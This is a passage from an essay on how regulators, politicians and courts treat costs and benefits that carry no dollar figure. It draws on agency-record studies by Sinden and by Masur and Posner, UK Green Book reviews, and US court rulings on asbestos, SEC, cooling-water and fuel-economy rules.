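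Chen (2017), in *Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State*, tested this on 1,004 people recruited online. They read a news story about a proposal to relax a rule on when truck drivers must rest. Every version quoted the head of a citizens' group on the danger to public safety. In some versions, the body behind the proposal defended it with a study that put costs and benefits in dollars. In the others, the newspaper said only that it had asked that body for comment. Support was about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who saw the dollar figures, although Chen had expected the figures to reduce it. The increase was not statistically significant until Chen adjusted for differences between the groups, chiefly in education, so the safer conclusion is that the figures did not reduce support.

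However, the comparison was between an argument with monetary figures and no argument, so any gain could have come from hearing a reason rather than from the numbers. Chen cites a Swedish experiment in which people objected more to a decision against road safety barriers when they were told that a committee had weighed the costs but not how large the costs were. He suggests that an explicit trade-off may offend people less when the stated costs are large. If he is right, the public could be more hostile to a trade-off described only in words than to one that is priced.

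Words can also outweigh numbers. Chang and colleagues acknowledge work on charitable donations by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, which found that the story of one victim draws more sympathy than statistics about many. The two findings are compatible because a sick child's story stirs emotion, while replacing "90 percent" with "highly likely" does not. An effect without a number may therefore get too little weight when it is described as "improved ecosystem function" and too much when it comes with a photograph. Officials who work from documents mostly see the first kind of description, while politicians, who also meet voters and lobbyists, see plenty of the second.

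### What politicians do with the ratio

*Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Nyborg, 1996) reports interviews with all 16 members of the parliamentary committee that had handled Norway's road plan for 1994 to 1997. For most projects, the plan gave a short description and a benefit-cost ratio, which was roughly the net benefit per krone invested. Projects with a ratio above 1 counted as efficient. The ratio covered travel time, accidents and noise. Planners described other environmental effects in words or physical units.

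The politicians did not defer to the ratio. The plan contained 17 new projects with ratios below 1, costing more than 2 billion kroner in total, and only one member objected, to one project. Two Conservatives saw the ratio of 0.2 for a bridge and tunnel to the island of Ytre Bremanger as a reason to look more closely, but one decided to respect the local consensus in favor and the other did not want a fight with the minister. Nyborg concludes that politicians used the ratio to pick out projects that needed attention, not to rank them, and that even in picking out projects they relied more on news of local conflict.

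Nyborg also showed the politicians a list of priced and unpriced consequences of a proposed link to another island, Vassøy. Planners had valued the saved travel time at 55 million kroner and the added noise at 1 million. Seven politicians called the saved time important, and seven called the noise important. Six named the look of a bridge in open landscape, which had no price. By Nyborg's count, 12 of the 16 weighed the effects very differently from the analysis.

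This is nearly the opposite of quantification fixation. But picking items from a list requires no trade-off, whereas participants in the experiments had to give up one thing to get another. The politicians also had convictions about roads and landscapes before they saw any figures, while the participants had no prior views about two imaginary engineers. Fixation may be strongest among readers with no prior view of a subject, who would include many officials reading about an unfamiliar pollutant.

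The politicians gave some unpriced effects more attention than others. Fourteen of the 16 cared about effects on business, although at least half found the official information on these inadequate, and they relied mostly on what firms and lobbyists told them. Only two singled out the bird reserve near Vassøy, though eight mentioned the environment in general. The committee had held about 70 hearings on the road plan in two months, and environmental groups were among the attendees. Evidently an effect without a price could still get attention if somebody argued for it, but that does little to protect a river with no organized defenders.

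Fourteen politicians were also skeptical of pricing things that nobody buys or sells. Seven said the price on accidents added nothing useful to the count, which was one extra accident with injuries every two years. They did not object to numbers in general. This fits Chen's distinction between counting an effect and pricing it, and suggests that some readers lose little when an agency gives only the count.

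Dutch politicians have given a similar account. In interviews with 28 of them and ten senior civil servants, covering transport decisions from 2003 to 2014, no politician claimed to judge projects by the analysis alone. Most could not recall an analysis that had led them to support or oppose a project. Many admitted praising analyses that supported their position and attacking those that did not. Members of parliament also complained that analyses arrived too late to influence them. For two road projects in 2014, together costing 1.7 billion euros, parliament received the analyses one and three working days before the debate.

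Politicians have a reason to say that they make up their own minds, so records of their decisions are a better test than their recollections. Even so, the interviews suggest something the experiments do not show, which is that a minister who can announce a positive total has less need to discuss the bird reserve in public. *Dutch politicians’ attitudes towards Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Mouter, 2017) reports that politicians like the method if the analyst is impartial and value it for listing all the effects of a project in an orderly way, but criticize it for killing political debate.

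### Finance ministries and the people who write bids

Finance ministers have to choose among projects they know less well. Dutch interviewees said some ministers treated a negative result as enough reason to block a project, and had more opportunity to do so when money was short. During the 2010 budget cuts, the government dropped some projects because of their poor results.

The UK Treasury has twice investigated whether its process relies too heavily on the benefit-cost ratio, which in the UK is total priced benefits divided by costs. Both reviews began with complaints that the *Green Book* was steering money away from poorer regions. The *Green Book Review 2020* (2020) found that many proposals did not clearly explain what they were for, so the choice among options came to depend on a ratio built from whatever benefits were easy to price. It did not blame the core method. Officials treated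 a ratio above some arbitrary threshold as good value and anything below it as poor value. The Treasury warned that this risked ignoring costs and benefits for which there might be good evidence but no price.

Bidders responded by putting considerable effort into raising the ratio, sometimes by including benefits that were unlikely to materialize. Local authorities without enough analysts hired consultants, who might be asked to produce a high ratio instead of a balanced appraisal. Bidders had little reason to spend money describing an unpriced effect, because it would not raise the score. The pressure also led them to price some effects badly, and critics who look only for missing numbers will overlook this error.

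Five years later, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) listed "continued over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios among its six main findings. The Treasury promised to state that it endorses no threshold and that a ratio below 1 does not automatically mean poor value. It also denied that it simply ranks projects with different aims by their ratios, and said the government properly considers effects nobody can price. The finding and the denial can both be true, because councils that expect a threshold may never submit projects whose main benefits have no price.

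Both reviews rest mainly on consultation, though the 2020 review also drew on some past business cases. They show that people inside and outside government believe the ratio is given too much weight, but they give no figure for how many good projects failed because of it. Most of their examples concern public spending, not regulation.

In February 2026 the Treasury issued a much shorter edition of *The Green Book*, and the notice on its web page lists value for money and benefit-cost ratios among the reframed subjects. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* describes the 2025 findings as a call for a change of emphasis, not a rejection of cost-benefit analysis. The Treasury had also tried to change the emphasis after the 2020 review, with new guidance on value for money and training for the officials who review bids, but it was still hearing the same complaint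 in 2025.

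## Agency records: how often effects go unmeasured and whether decisions follow the total

Finding out how often an important effect goes without a number requires reading the analyses one at a time, because the complaints that the UK Treasury collected do not show this. American law professors have done that reading for two large sets of federal rules.

Sinden chose EPA because people often call its analyses the best in government. She started with 52 major rules that OIRA had finished reviewing between October 2002 and September 2015. She excluded two that EPA had written with other agencies, one that it never finished, and four that loosened regulation, which reversed the roles of costs and benefits. Of the remaining 45 analyses, 33 were for rules under the Clean Air Act. All 45 left several types of benefit without a dollar value, and three gave no dollar value to any benefit.

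Sinden also found that EPA called the benefits it left out "important," "significant," "substantial" or something equivalent in 36 of the 45 analyses (80 percent). It did so without qualification in 27 and with a hedge such as "potentially" in nine.

Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, covered every agency but used a coarser test. They checked whether agencies had put a number on the costs and on the benefits of all 106 major rules from 2010 through 2013. Only two rules had full numbers for both, and 48 had partial numbers for both. Nine had a number for benefits but none for costs, 36 had the reverse, and 11 had no number for either, so 47 rules had no number for any benefit. A rule among the 48 could lack a number for one trivial benefit or for nearly all of its benefits.

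Sinden summarizes two earlier studies that had similar findings. David Driesen examined OIRA's review of 25 environmental, health and safety rules and in 2006 called the problem of unquantifiable benefits "pervasive." Renda scored European Commission assessments and found that only 14 percent quantified all or nearly all of the benefits.

OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) has the most recent official US figures, covering 58 major rules that executive agencies issued in fiscal year 2023. Agencies put dollar values on both benefits and costs for 19 rules, only costs for ten, and only benefits for one. Most of the others mainly move money between groups, as Medicare payment rules do. The Regulatory Review reports that 36.7 percent of 30 rules "did not quantify either costs or benefits." That percentage matches the 11 rules with dollar values for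 only benefits or only costs, although the wording suggests that those rules had no numbers at all.

| Analyses | Number | Share that priced no benefits |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, major rules, 2002–2015 (Sinden) | 45 | 7% |
| All US agencies, major rules, 2010–2013 (Masur and Posner) | 106 | 44% |
| European Commission, first assessments (Renda) | 70 | 72% |
| US executive agencies, fiscal 2023, rules with a price on at least one side (OMB) | 30 | 33% |

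The last row leaves out rules for which agencies monetized neither benefits nor costs. On that basis, Masur and Posner's figure would be 36 of 95, or 38 percent, so the rate changed little over a decade, though it was much worse in between. In fiscal year 2021, agencies monetized both benefits and costs for only eight major rules and costs alone for 20 others, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government’s Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025).

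Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from differences among agencies. EPA and the Departments of Energy and Transportation wrote 35 of the 50 analyses in which Masur and Posner found figures for both costs and benefits. The Departments of Health and Human Services and the Interior wrote 32 of the 56 that lacked figures for one or both. The Department of Agriculture issued four rules and gave no figure for the benefits of any of them. One of the four required country-of-origin labels on food, and researchers had already measured what shoppers would pay for that information.

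### Missing data, or data nobody collected

EPA explained the gaps in 44 of the 45 analyses Sinden studied, always blaming missing information or methods, or a shortage of time or resources. It mentioned time, money or resources in more than two thirds of the analyses. Sinden was surprised that none described a benefit as intangible or impossible to value in money. Masur and Posner found much the same across the government. Of the 104 rules with something missing, agencies blamed missing data or inadequate models in 77 and claimed in only nine that an effect was unquantifiable in principle. Ackerman and Heinzerling's view that life and nature are priceless is therefore almost absent from agencies' explanations. But agencies are under orders to quantify what they can, so officials who share that view have good reason to blame the data instead.

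Masur and Posner think agencies could have found many of the missing numbers. For example, the Department of Homeland Security changed a rule so that some immigrants could stay with their American relatives while it processed their papers. The department said it could not price the benefit because it did not know how long people had been waiting abroad. Masur and Posner suspect that the department has such records, and point out that it could have run a short survey.

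In other cases the agency had only one of the two figures it needed to estimate a benefit. The Justice Department's rule on preventing rape in prisons cost $468.5 million a year. The department estimated the dollar value of preventing one rape but would not estimate how many the rule would prevent. After the BP oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department tightened safety rules for deepwater drilling. It noted that one well in 4,123 had suffered a catastrophic spill, but put no value on avoiding another. BP's own costs from the spill had reached $42.2 billion by early 2013, or about $10 million for each of the 4,123 wells. That figure is crude and was not available in 2010, but it is more informative than no estimate at all.

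Agencies may also prefer to leave a benefit unpriced. Masur and Posner suspect that an agency is embarrassed to issue a rule that fails its own cost-benefit test, and that industry may answer a shaky estimate with a lower one. If they are right, some officials expect an unpriced benefit to hurt a rule less than a small estimate would, which would be strange if readers treated unpriced benefits as zero.

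### How large the omissions are

Sinden's 80 percent depends on EPA's choice of words. An agency might call a missing benefit important out of habit, or to defend a rule whose monetized benefits look small. The absence of such a word is also weak evidence that the missing benefits are unimportant. For example, EPA did not call the missing benefits significant in its analysis of a rule on renovating homes with lead paint. The analysis put a dollar value on the earnings that young children would lose through lower IQ and the cost of treating adults' heart disease, but left out all of lead's other health effects and any effects on children who spend time in a friend's renovated house.

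Some omitted effects are small. A 2013 rule requiring more flying hours for airline copilots had $23 million in priced benefits and $312.7 million in costs, and the Department of Transportation thought the unpriced benefits were minor. The department issued the rule because Congress required it to.

A better test of whether an omission matters is whether it could change the sign of the total. For 30 of Sinden's 45 rules, the priced benefits already exceeded the costs, so including the missing benefits could only have increased the net benefit. The missing benefits could have reversed the sign for at most the other 15, a third of the rules, where the priced benefits fell short of the costs or might have done, depending on the estimates used. EPA called the missing benefits important in eight of those 15 and carried out a break-even analysis for only three of the eight.

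But a rule can have a positive total and still be too weak. Suppose a mild version of a pollution rule costs $100 million a year and has $130 million in priced benefits, while a strict version costs $150 million and has $160 million. The agency chooses the mild version because its net benefit is $30 million, compared with $10 million for the strict one. If the strict version also protects a wetland worth $40 million that the mild one does not, its true net benefit is $50 million and the agency has chosen the wrong rule. This error is nearly impossible to find in the records, because EPA seldom made this comparison. Sinden found that 18 of the 45 analyses covered only the version EPA adopted, and another 14 covered two or three versions.

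Masur and Posner offer some reassurance about rules with no priced benefits. These cost about $150 million each on average, compared with $750 million for rules with both costs and benefits priced, and the most expensive of them implemented the Affordable Care Act, which left the agency no choice. Figures from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, show the reverse for fiscal years 2020 to 2022. Its *White House report reveals tens of billions in new annual regulatory costs* puts the 56 rules with only costs priced at $40.5 billion a year, or more than $700 million each, and the 31 rules with both priced at $13 billion, or about $420 million each.

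### Missing costs

Agencies also leave out costs, though the omissions they admit to look smaller than those for benefits. Of Masur and Posner's 48 rules with some numbers for both costs and benefits, 28 left out some costs. Most of these were the expense of running the new scheme, often for the agency itself, and the rest included state revenue lost when hunters spend less. Masur and Posner sensibly attribute the imbalance to incentives. A company that faces a large cost will tell the agency how large it is, and an agency that ignores the figure risks losing in court, but nobody has the same incentive to submit an estimate of a benefit such as the value of a marsh.

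This evidence supports the critics' premise that most of the missing effects are benefits, but it has two weaknesses. Such a study can find only the omissions that an agency mentions, and Masur and Posner say that agencies wrongly leave unemployment out of their costs. The evidence also may not hold for financial regulation. OMB says that independent agencies usually estimate the cost of the paperwork that a disclosure rule requires, but not the cost of changing how a market works, so the largest missing number could easily be a cost.

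### League tables of regulations

In the 1980s and 1990s, several scholars ranked federal regulations by their results on a cost-benefit test or by their cost per life saved. *Grading the Government* (Parker 2003) examined three of these scorecards, whose figures critics of regulation had used for more than a decade. One put the cost of some rules as high as $72 billion per life saved. Another attributed more than 60,000 deaths a year to irrational regulation.

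Such a ranking can mislead. The hypothetical rule that costs $100 million a year, prevents four deaths and protects a river would score $25 million per life saved, which treats protecting the river as worth nothing. Unless the scorer first subtracts the value of a rule's other benefits from its cost, a rule that mainly protects rivers will look like an extremely expensive way to save lives.

The economist Robert Hahn, one of those Parker criticized, replied in *The Economic Analysis of Regulation* (2004). Hahn had compiled a set of 136 rules. Where the agency had not estimated a rule's benefits, he sometimes did so himself, but he entered zero for dozens of rules. According to Masur and Posner's account, the set included rules that required double hulls on oil tankers and protected farm workers from pesticides. EPA's 1995 rule on municipal waste incinerators covered seven kinds of pollutant,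 but EPA could put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing only three. Hahn disregarded the gains from reducing the other four, which were dioxin, cadmium, mercury and lead. Parker objected that those gains were worth more than zero.

Hahn gave three reasons for counting unpriced effects as zero: it encourages agencies to supply better numbers, any other figure "seems totally arbitrary," and officials should consider the unpriced effects alongside the total anyway. Masur and Posner reject all three. They argue that pressing an agency for data is pointless if it cannot get the data at a reasonable cost, and that an experienced official's guess is better than zero. They add that if officials may properly let an unpriced benefit outweigh the total, Hahn has no basis for saying that they acted wrongly when they did.

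The objection to the third reason is the strongest. An official who reads the analysis can weigh the dioxin against a negative total, but someone who reads in a league table that the rule failed won't know about the dioxin. The first reason also has a drawback, because Hahn sets unpriced costs at zero too, which rewards an agency for not measuring them. Hahn could have avoided all these difficulties by listing rules with unpriced effects as undecided, although the headline result would have been less striking.

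Parker also criticized EPA for describing at length how toxic the metals were without saying whether current emissions were dangerous or how much of the danger came from incinerators. Parker (2006) later argued in *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement* that such errors are inherent in scorecards that use only numbers.

Official totals can have the same effect. In 2014 OMB announced that federal rules from President Obama's first term had produced annual net benefits of $200 billion. Sinden complains that readers had to turn several pages before learning that the estimates were incomplete. In the 2025 report, OMB mentions the limitations in its opening summary, right after the totals. It also warns that adding up estimates from different rules may not make sense in some cases.

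Other accounts leave out benefits entirely. The Competitive Enterprise Institute adds rules with no monetized benefits to what it calls the regulatory burden. It counts 208 such rules since 2001 and puts their combined cost at about $94 billion a year. OMB's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* covers the first year of a budget that counts only costs, and reports that the year's repeals saved $211.8 billion in present and future costs.

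### Do officials follow the total?

Agencies often issue rules that have a negative total, so a negative total evidently does not stop a rule by itself. Masur and Posner's sample includes 32 rules with a positive cost and no priced benefit, which makes their totals negative. The 15 EPA rules with an actual or possible shortfall also reached the final stage, and for 12 of them the shortfall exceeded half the costs on at least some of the estimates.

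However, many of these agencies had little choice. The law on copilots' flying hours did not allow the Department of Transportation to act on its own figures. Parts of the Clean Air Act prohibit EPA from considering cost. When EPA set a new standard for sulfur dioxide in 2010, it published an analysis and stated that it had not taken the results into account. In such cases, leaving a benefit out of the total should have no effect on the standard.

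Where agencies had at least partial numbers for both costs and benefits, the totals were nearly always positive. Priced benefits exceeded costs in 44 of Masur and Posner's 48 rules, and a legal obligation explains three of the four exceptions. This could be because agencies drop rules with negative totals or because they stop pricing benefits once the total turns positive, and the published documents would look the same in either case. The second possibility would explain why so many analyses are incomplete.

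In 2012, Stuart Shapiro, the former OIRA analyst, and John Morrall, who had published an early scorecard, tested whether more careful analysis led to rules with larger net benefits. According to Sinden, they calculated the net benefits of 109 rules from 2000 to 2009 that had money values for costs and benefits. They then scored each rule's analysis on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether it compared alternatives and discussed uncertainty. They found almost no connection between the scores and net benefits. Political attention seemed to matter more, since rules that drew few public comments tended to have higher net benefits.

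Sinden objects that the study measured success by the priced total and never considered that the total might be a poor guide to a rule's real effects. Her objection can be taken further, because an official who reads the whole analysis, including the parts in words, will sometimes approve a rule with a low total when an unpriced benefit makes up the difference. The weak connection between totals and decisions is therefore consistent both with officials ignoring the analysis and with officials reading it as Circular A-4 recommends.

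In a 1996 article, George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper examined EPA's decisions about cancer-causing pesticides, asbestos products and toxic air pollutants. EPA was more likely to ban a use if the ban would prevent more cancers and less likely if it would cost more, so it did respond to measured effects. But it was willing to spend far more to prevent a cancer than the usual value of a statistical life would justify. The extra spending might partly reflect unquantified benefits, such as less harm to wildlife, but it might also reflect public fear of cancer or overspending. The statistics do not separate these explanations.

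In a wider survey of the evidence, *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, Hahn and Tetlock (2008) called the relationship between analysis and policy decisions "tenuous" and found that the analyses often fell short of accepted guidelines. They also judged that 14 of 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 with substantial priced benefits and costs would probably fail a cost-benefit test. Sinden points out that they counted these failures as if unpriced effects did not exist, although they had already conceded that such effects could change the result in particular cases.

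Other researchers have tried to measure directly whether agencies use their analyses. The Regulatory Review's *A New Measure of the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* describes a report card project in which experts rate each analysis from zero to five on both its quality and its use. The ratings of use come closer to showing whether analysis affects decisions, but an agency that decided on other grounds can still write that the analysis guided it.

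### Rules that never appear in the data

If the total has little influence on decisions, leaving an effect out of it makes little difference to them, and the critics' complaint about decisions is much weaker. The effect may still get no weight, because an official who ignores the numbers may also ignore the written description of the effect.

But all these studies of US agencies cover only rules that the agencies issued, which could hide much of the total's influence. Suppose officials consider 100 possible rules, and 50 have negative totals because their main benefits have no price. The officials drop 40 of those 50 because of the totals and issue the other ten, along with the 50 rules whose totals are positive. A researcher who studies the 60 issued rules will see the ten with negative totals but not the 40 that were dropped, and may wrongly conclude that officials feel free to disregard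 the total.

Nobody knows how many such rules there are, but people on both sides of the dispute think they exist. Heinzerling's account of EPA staff worrying about OMB from the outset implies that they do, and Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, wrote that an agency is "unlikely to attempt to go forward" with a rule whose priced benefits are less than its costs. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Masur and Posner that people used to think the commission biased its analyses against new safety rules by refusing to quantify any benefit except the effects on human health. Masur and Posner could not verify this, but they think it likely that missing numbers often lead to too little regulation.

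## Court rulings: what weight judges give to effects without a number

After OIRA clears a rule, a company or campaign group that the rule harms can still challenge it in court. The challengers can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, or under the statute that authorized the rule. Judges do not enforce Circular A-4, and Executive Order 12866 states that it gives nobody a right to sue. If the challengers win, the court can vacate (cancel) the rule or send it back to the agency for a better justification.

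### What "arbitrary and capricious" means

Under the 1946 law, courts must strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious." The usual test comes from a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on car safety, which the Ninth Circuit quotes in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). A rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely overlooked an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. Judges may not uphold the rule for a reason the agency did not give.

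This test does not mention numbers, so the sign of an agency's total does not determine whether it passes. But some statutes set a stricter test or list effects that the agency must consider. Two of the best-known rulings on missing numbers involved such statutes, so they are weaker guides to rules under other statutes than their reputation suggests.

### Asbestos and the lives after 2000

In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned most products containing asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral whose dust causes lung cancer. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. But it counted only the lives saved over thirteen years, up to 2000, and called any saved later "unquantified benefits."

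For asbestos pipe, EPA expected the ban to save about three lives by 2000 at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. It argued that the lives saved after 2000 justified the cost. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, rejected this argument for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. He accepted that unquantified benefits can "tip the balance in close cases" but held that they cannot serve as a "trump card" to justify a rule whatever its cost.

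Smith was right to fault EPA for counting only thirteen years of benefits. The agency left out later lives because it stopped counting, not because they were hard to measure in the way a marsh is. At $10 million a life, a generous figure for 1989, and ignoring discounting, the pipe ban would have been worth its cost if it saved 13 to 23 lives in all. EPA could have said whether the ban was likely to save another 10 to 20 lives after 2000. But Smith then made the opposite mistake. Just after writing that the true benefits were unknown, he condemned the ban using costs per life that left out everyone it would save after 2000.

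Smith also faulted EPA for refusing to assess the harm from substitutes for asbestos. EPA conceded that some of them cause cancer, and there was credible evidence that brakes without asbestos could lead to more deaths on the road. Smith held that EPA had to consider such dangers once somebody produced credible evidence of them, though he did not expect it to test every substitute.

The statute made EPA's task unusually hard by requiring "substantial evidence," a stricter test than the usual one, and the "least burdensome" rule that would reduce the risk enough. EPA had not worked out what milder measures, such as labels or workplace controls, would achieve, so the ban would probably have failed even if EPA had counted every life it would save. Congress dropped the least-burdensome requirement in 2016. Rothschild (2024) sets out to debunk myths about the asbestos rule and describes a battle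 between EPA and OMB over the rule's cost-benefit analysis.

### A missing cost at the Securities and Exchange Commission

In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule to help shareholders nominate company directors. A company would have to list a shareholder's candidates in its own voting materials if the shareholder had held at least 3 percent of the votes for three years. The SEC expected the rule to reduce printing and postage costs and lead to better-run companies. It also expected some companies to spend money opposing these candidates, but did not estimate how much.

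In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), Judge Ginsburg vacated the SEC's rule, writing for the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal regulations. The SEC had not estimated what companies would spend on election contests, although the Chamber of Commerce had told it that recent ones cost large companies $4 million to $14 million and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million. The SEC answered that directors might choose not to fight, which Ginsburg dismissed as speculation. He wrote that the SEC should at least have been willing to "hazard a guess," a phrase from a 2004 case that a consumer group had won against the federal truck safety agency. The D.C. Circuit had already ruled against the SEC in a similar case over mutual funds. According to The Regulatory Review, the SEC said in that case that it could not tell how funds would comply,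 and the court replied that it still had to estimate the cost as well as it could.

The SEC's claims about benefits failed too, because Ginsburg thought the agency had relied on two weak studies and brushed aside others that pointed the other way. The lack of a dollar figure was not the reason. One of the studies the SEC brushed aside found that companies where dissident directors won seats did 19 to 40 percent worse than their peers over the next two years. Securities law also requires the SEC to consider a rule's effect on "efficiency, competition, and capital formation," a requirement most agencies do not have.

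Even so, the ruling alarmed regulators. A 2013 law review note, *The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable*, suggested it might be among the most significant administrative law cases in a generation. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, wrote that courts seemed to require a high degree of quantification from financial regulators, although the costs and benefits of preventing another financial crisis are exceptionally hard to specify.

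### The fish in the cooling water

Power plants draw in river water to cool their equipment, and the flow crushes fish against the intake screens or sucks them into the cooling system. The about 500 plants covered by a 2004 EPA rule took in more than 214 billion gallons a day, trapping over 3.4 billion fish and other organisms a year. The Clean Water Act requires these intakes to use the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact."

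EPA considered making every plant recirculate its water, which could cut fish deaths by up to 98 percent but would cost about $3.5 billion a year. It chose a weaker standard that cost $389 million a year. That standard required plants to reduce the number of fish crushed against the screens by 80 to 95 percent, and required some plants to also reduce the number sucked in by 60 to 90 percent. A plant could get an exemption if its costs were "significantly greater than" the benefits.

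EPA estimated that the standard would save 1.4 billion organisms a year. It put a dollar value only on what people gain from using the fish, mainly by catching them, which came to $83 million a year. Critics said this figure left out 98 percent of the fish. EPA described the fish's non-use value as indeterminate. This is the amount people would pay to keep fish alive even if they never caught or ate them.

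The priced benefits therefore fell $306 million a year short of the costs. That shortfall is about 22 cents for each organism saved, or less than $3 a year for each US household at the time. EPA adopted the rule anyway, either because it thought the unpriced fish were worth that much or because the statute required it to act.

Environmental groups and several states sued for stricter limits, and a federal appeals court held that the statute barred EPA from weighing costs against benefits. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that the statute allowed EPA to make the comparison but did not require it. Dorf on Law's *Giving Cost/Benefit a Bad Name* (2009) describes the vote as 5-1-3. Justice Breyer agreed that EPA could compare costs with benefits, but thought Congress had meant to restrict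 the practice. He also wanted EPA to explain why it had made exemptions easier to get. The other three justices dissented.

Scalia referred in passing to the rule's "relatively meager financial benefits." Thomas McGarity, a law professor, calls the remark a classic case of what Tribe had called the dwarfing of soft variables. McGarity argues that Scalia must have essentially ignored a large part of the benefits, because the value of that part was unknown.

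McGarity's criticism applies to the remark but not to the decision. Scalia did write "financial," and he mentioned the 1.4 billion organisms and the indeterminate benefits in the same sentence. He was showing that EPA had not required benefits to equal costs, and the low figure helped his argument because EPA had adopted the rule despite it. The justices had agreed to decide only whether EPA could compare costs with benefits, so they did not rule on what the fish were worth or whether EPA had valued them properly. The remark still shows how someone who knows about an unpriced benefit can sum up a rule by its priced benefits alone.

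The exemptions posed a greater danger to the unpriced fish. Suppose a plant must spend $5 million a year to protect fish with a priced value of $1 million a year. An official who granted an exemption based on those figures would be assuming that the unpriced fish were worth less than $4 million a year. EPA had already suspended the rule in 2007, so the ruling did not put these exemptions into effect.

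### Carbon dioxide left out of a fuel economy rule

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA*, the judges objected that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had left a benefit without a dollar value. The agency had set fuel economy standards for pickup trucks, vans and SUVs built from 2008 to 2011. For 2011 models, it raised the standard until the cost of the next improvement equaled the value of its benefits, including the fuel saved. It gave no value to the reduction in carbon dioxide emissions, saying that published estimates varied too much.

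With this method, leaving out a benefit lowers the standard. Suppose fuel is worth $2.00 a gallon and the next improvement costs $2.10 for each gallon it saves. The improvement fails the test if only fuel savings count, but passes if avoiding the carbon emissions from a gallon is valued at 15 cents, a figure that one environmental group gave NHTSA.

NHTSA's lawyer told the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals that the agency had placed no value on carbon reductions, and that this differed from valuing them at zero. "We fail to see the difference," the judges wrote. The lawyer had admitted that the range of estimates started at $3 a ton, so the value was "certainly not zero." The judges also doubted that the estimates varied as much as NHTSA claimed. Several groups had recommended $50 per ton of carbon, and so had a National Academy of Sciences committee whose work NHTSA used elsewhere in the rule.

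This is almost exactly the critics' argument, and a federal court accepted it. But the judges did not hold that agencies must put a dollar value on every benefit. NHTSA had left the carbon benefit out of both its calculations and its written discussion, although it covered the effects on carmakers' sales and jobs. It had also stated that it chose the standard for 2011 on the basis of monetized net benefits, so a benefit left out of the total had no weight in the decision. An agency that described the carbon benefit and explained how it had affected the standard would have had a stronger defense.

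### A benefit described only in words

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates trading in futures and similar contracts, won with a defense of that kind. In 2012 it required many mutual funds that trade in these markets to register and report on their activities, saying the data would help regulators spot threats to the financial system. Business groups complained that the CFTC had not quantified how much the data would help prevent a future crisis.

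In *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2013), Judge Sentelle upheld the CFTC's rule. He wrote that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable" and that the CFTC had met its duty by discussing the benefit in words. The agency's statute required it to "consider" and "evaluate" costs and benefits, and Sentelle noted that Congress says so clearly when it wants rigorous quantitative analysis. When the business groups also objected that the CFTC lacked market data, he pointed out that the rule they were challenging would collect it.

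Sentelle also let the CFTC leave out some costs. The agency planned a second rule to harmonize its requirements with the SEC's, and the business groups wanted it to count the costs of that rule. Sentelle replied that nobody can calculate the cost of a regulation that does not exist yet, and that the groups could challenge the second rule when it came out.

Two judges on this panel, including Sentelle, had also sat on the panel that vacated the SEC's shareholder rule two years earlier, so a change of judges does not easily explain the different results. Sentelle said the results differed because the SEC, unlike the CFTC, had failed to ask whether existing regulation already met the need. The available data also differed, since companies had records of what election contests cost but nobody had records of financial crises prevented by better reporting.

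### Rulings since 2023

The Fifth Circuit has recently gone further than the D.C. Circuit did in the CFTC case. In 2023 it struck down a federal rule requiring tracking devices on charter fishing boats, partly because the benefits did not bear a reasonable relation to the costs. The government had also failed to address the boat owners' objections about privacy, a cost with no market price. Later that year the court ruled against the SEC over a rule on share buybacks. The SEC had said it could not quantify many of the rule's effects, and the court held that the agency had not properly considered the challengers' suggestions for doing so.

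In February 2026 a federal trial court in Texas relied on the fishing boat decision to vacate a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that required merging companies to submit more information. The FTC said the rule would help it detect illegal mergers and save staff resources. The court found that the agency had substantiated neither benefit and that the costs were significant and widespread.

The FTC's and CFTC's rules both made firms hand over information so that a regulator could spot trouble earlier. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit accepted the CFTC's description of that benefit without a number, but in 2026 the Texas court did not accept a similar description from the FTC. The statutes differ, and the agencies' explanations may have differed in quality. But business groups can often choose where to sue, so an agency whose rule has an unmeasured benefit now has to plan for the stricter court.

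The Supreme Court has not changed the basic test. In 2024 it ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Scalia had relied on that deference in the cooling water case, but the Court left its earlier decisions in place, so EPA may still weigh costs against benefits when it regulates cooling water. Under other unclear statutes, judges will now decide for themselves whether an agency may do so.

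A January 2026 EPA decision raises the question of whether an agency can lawfully stop pricing a benefit it used to price. In a rule on combustion turbines, EPA announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on reductions in fine particles and ozone. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) quotes EPA's explanation that the earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision."

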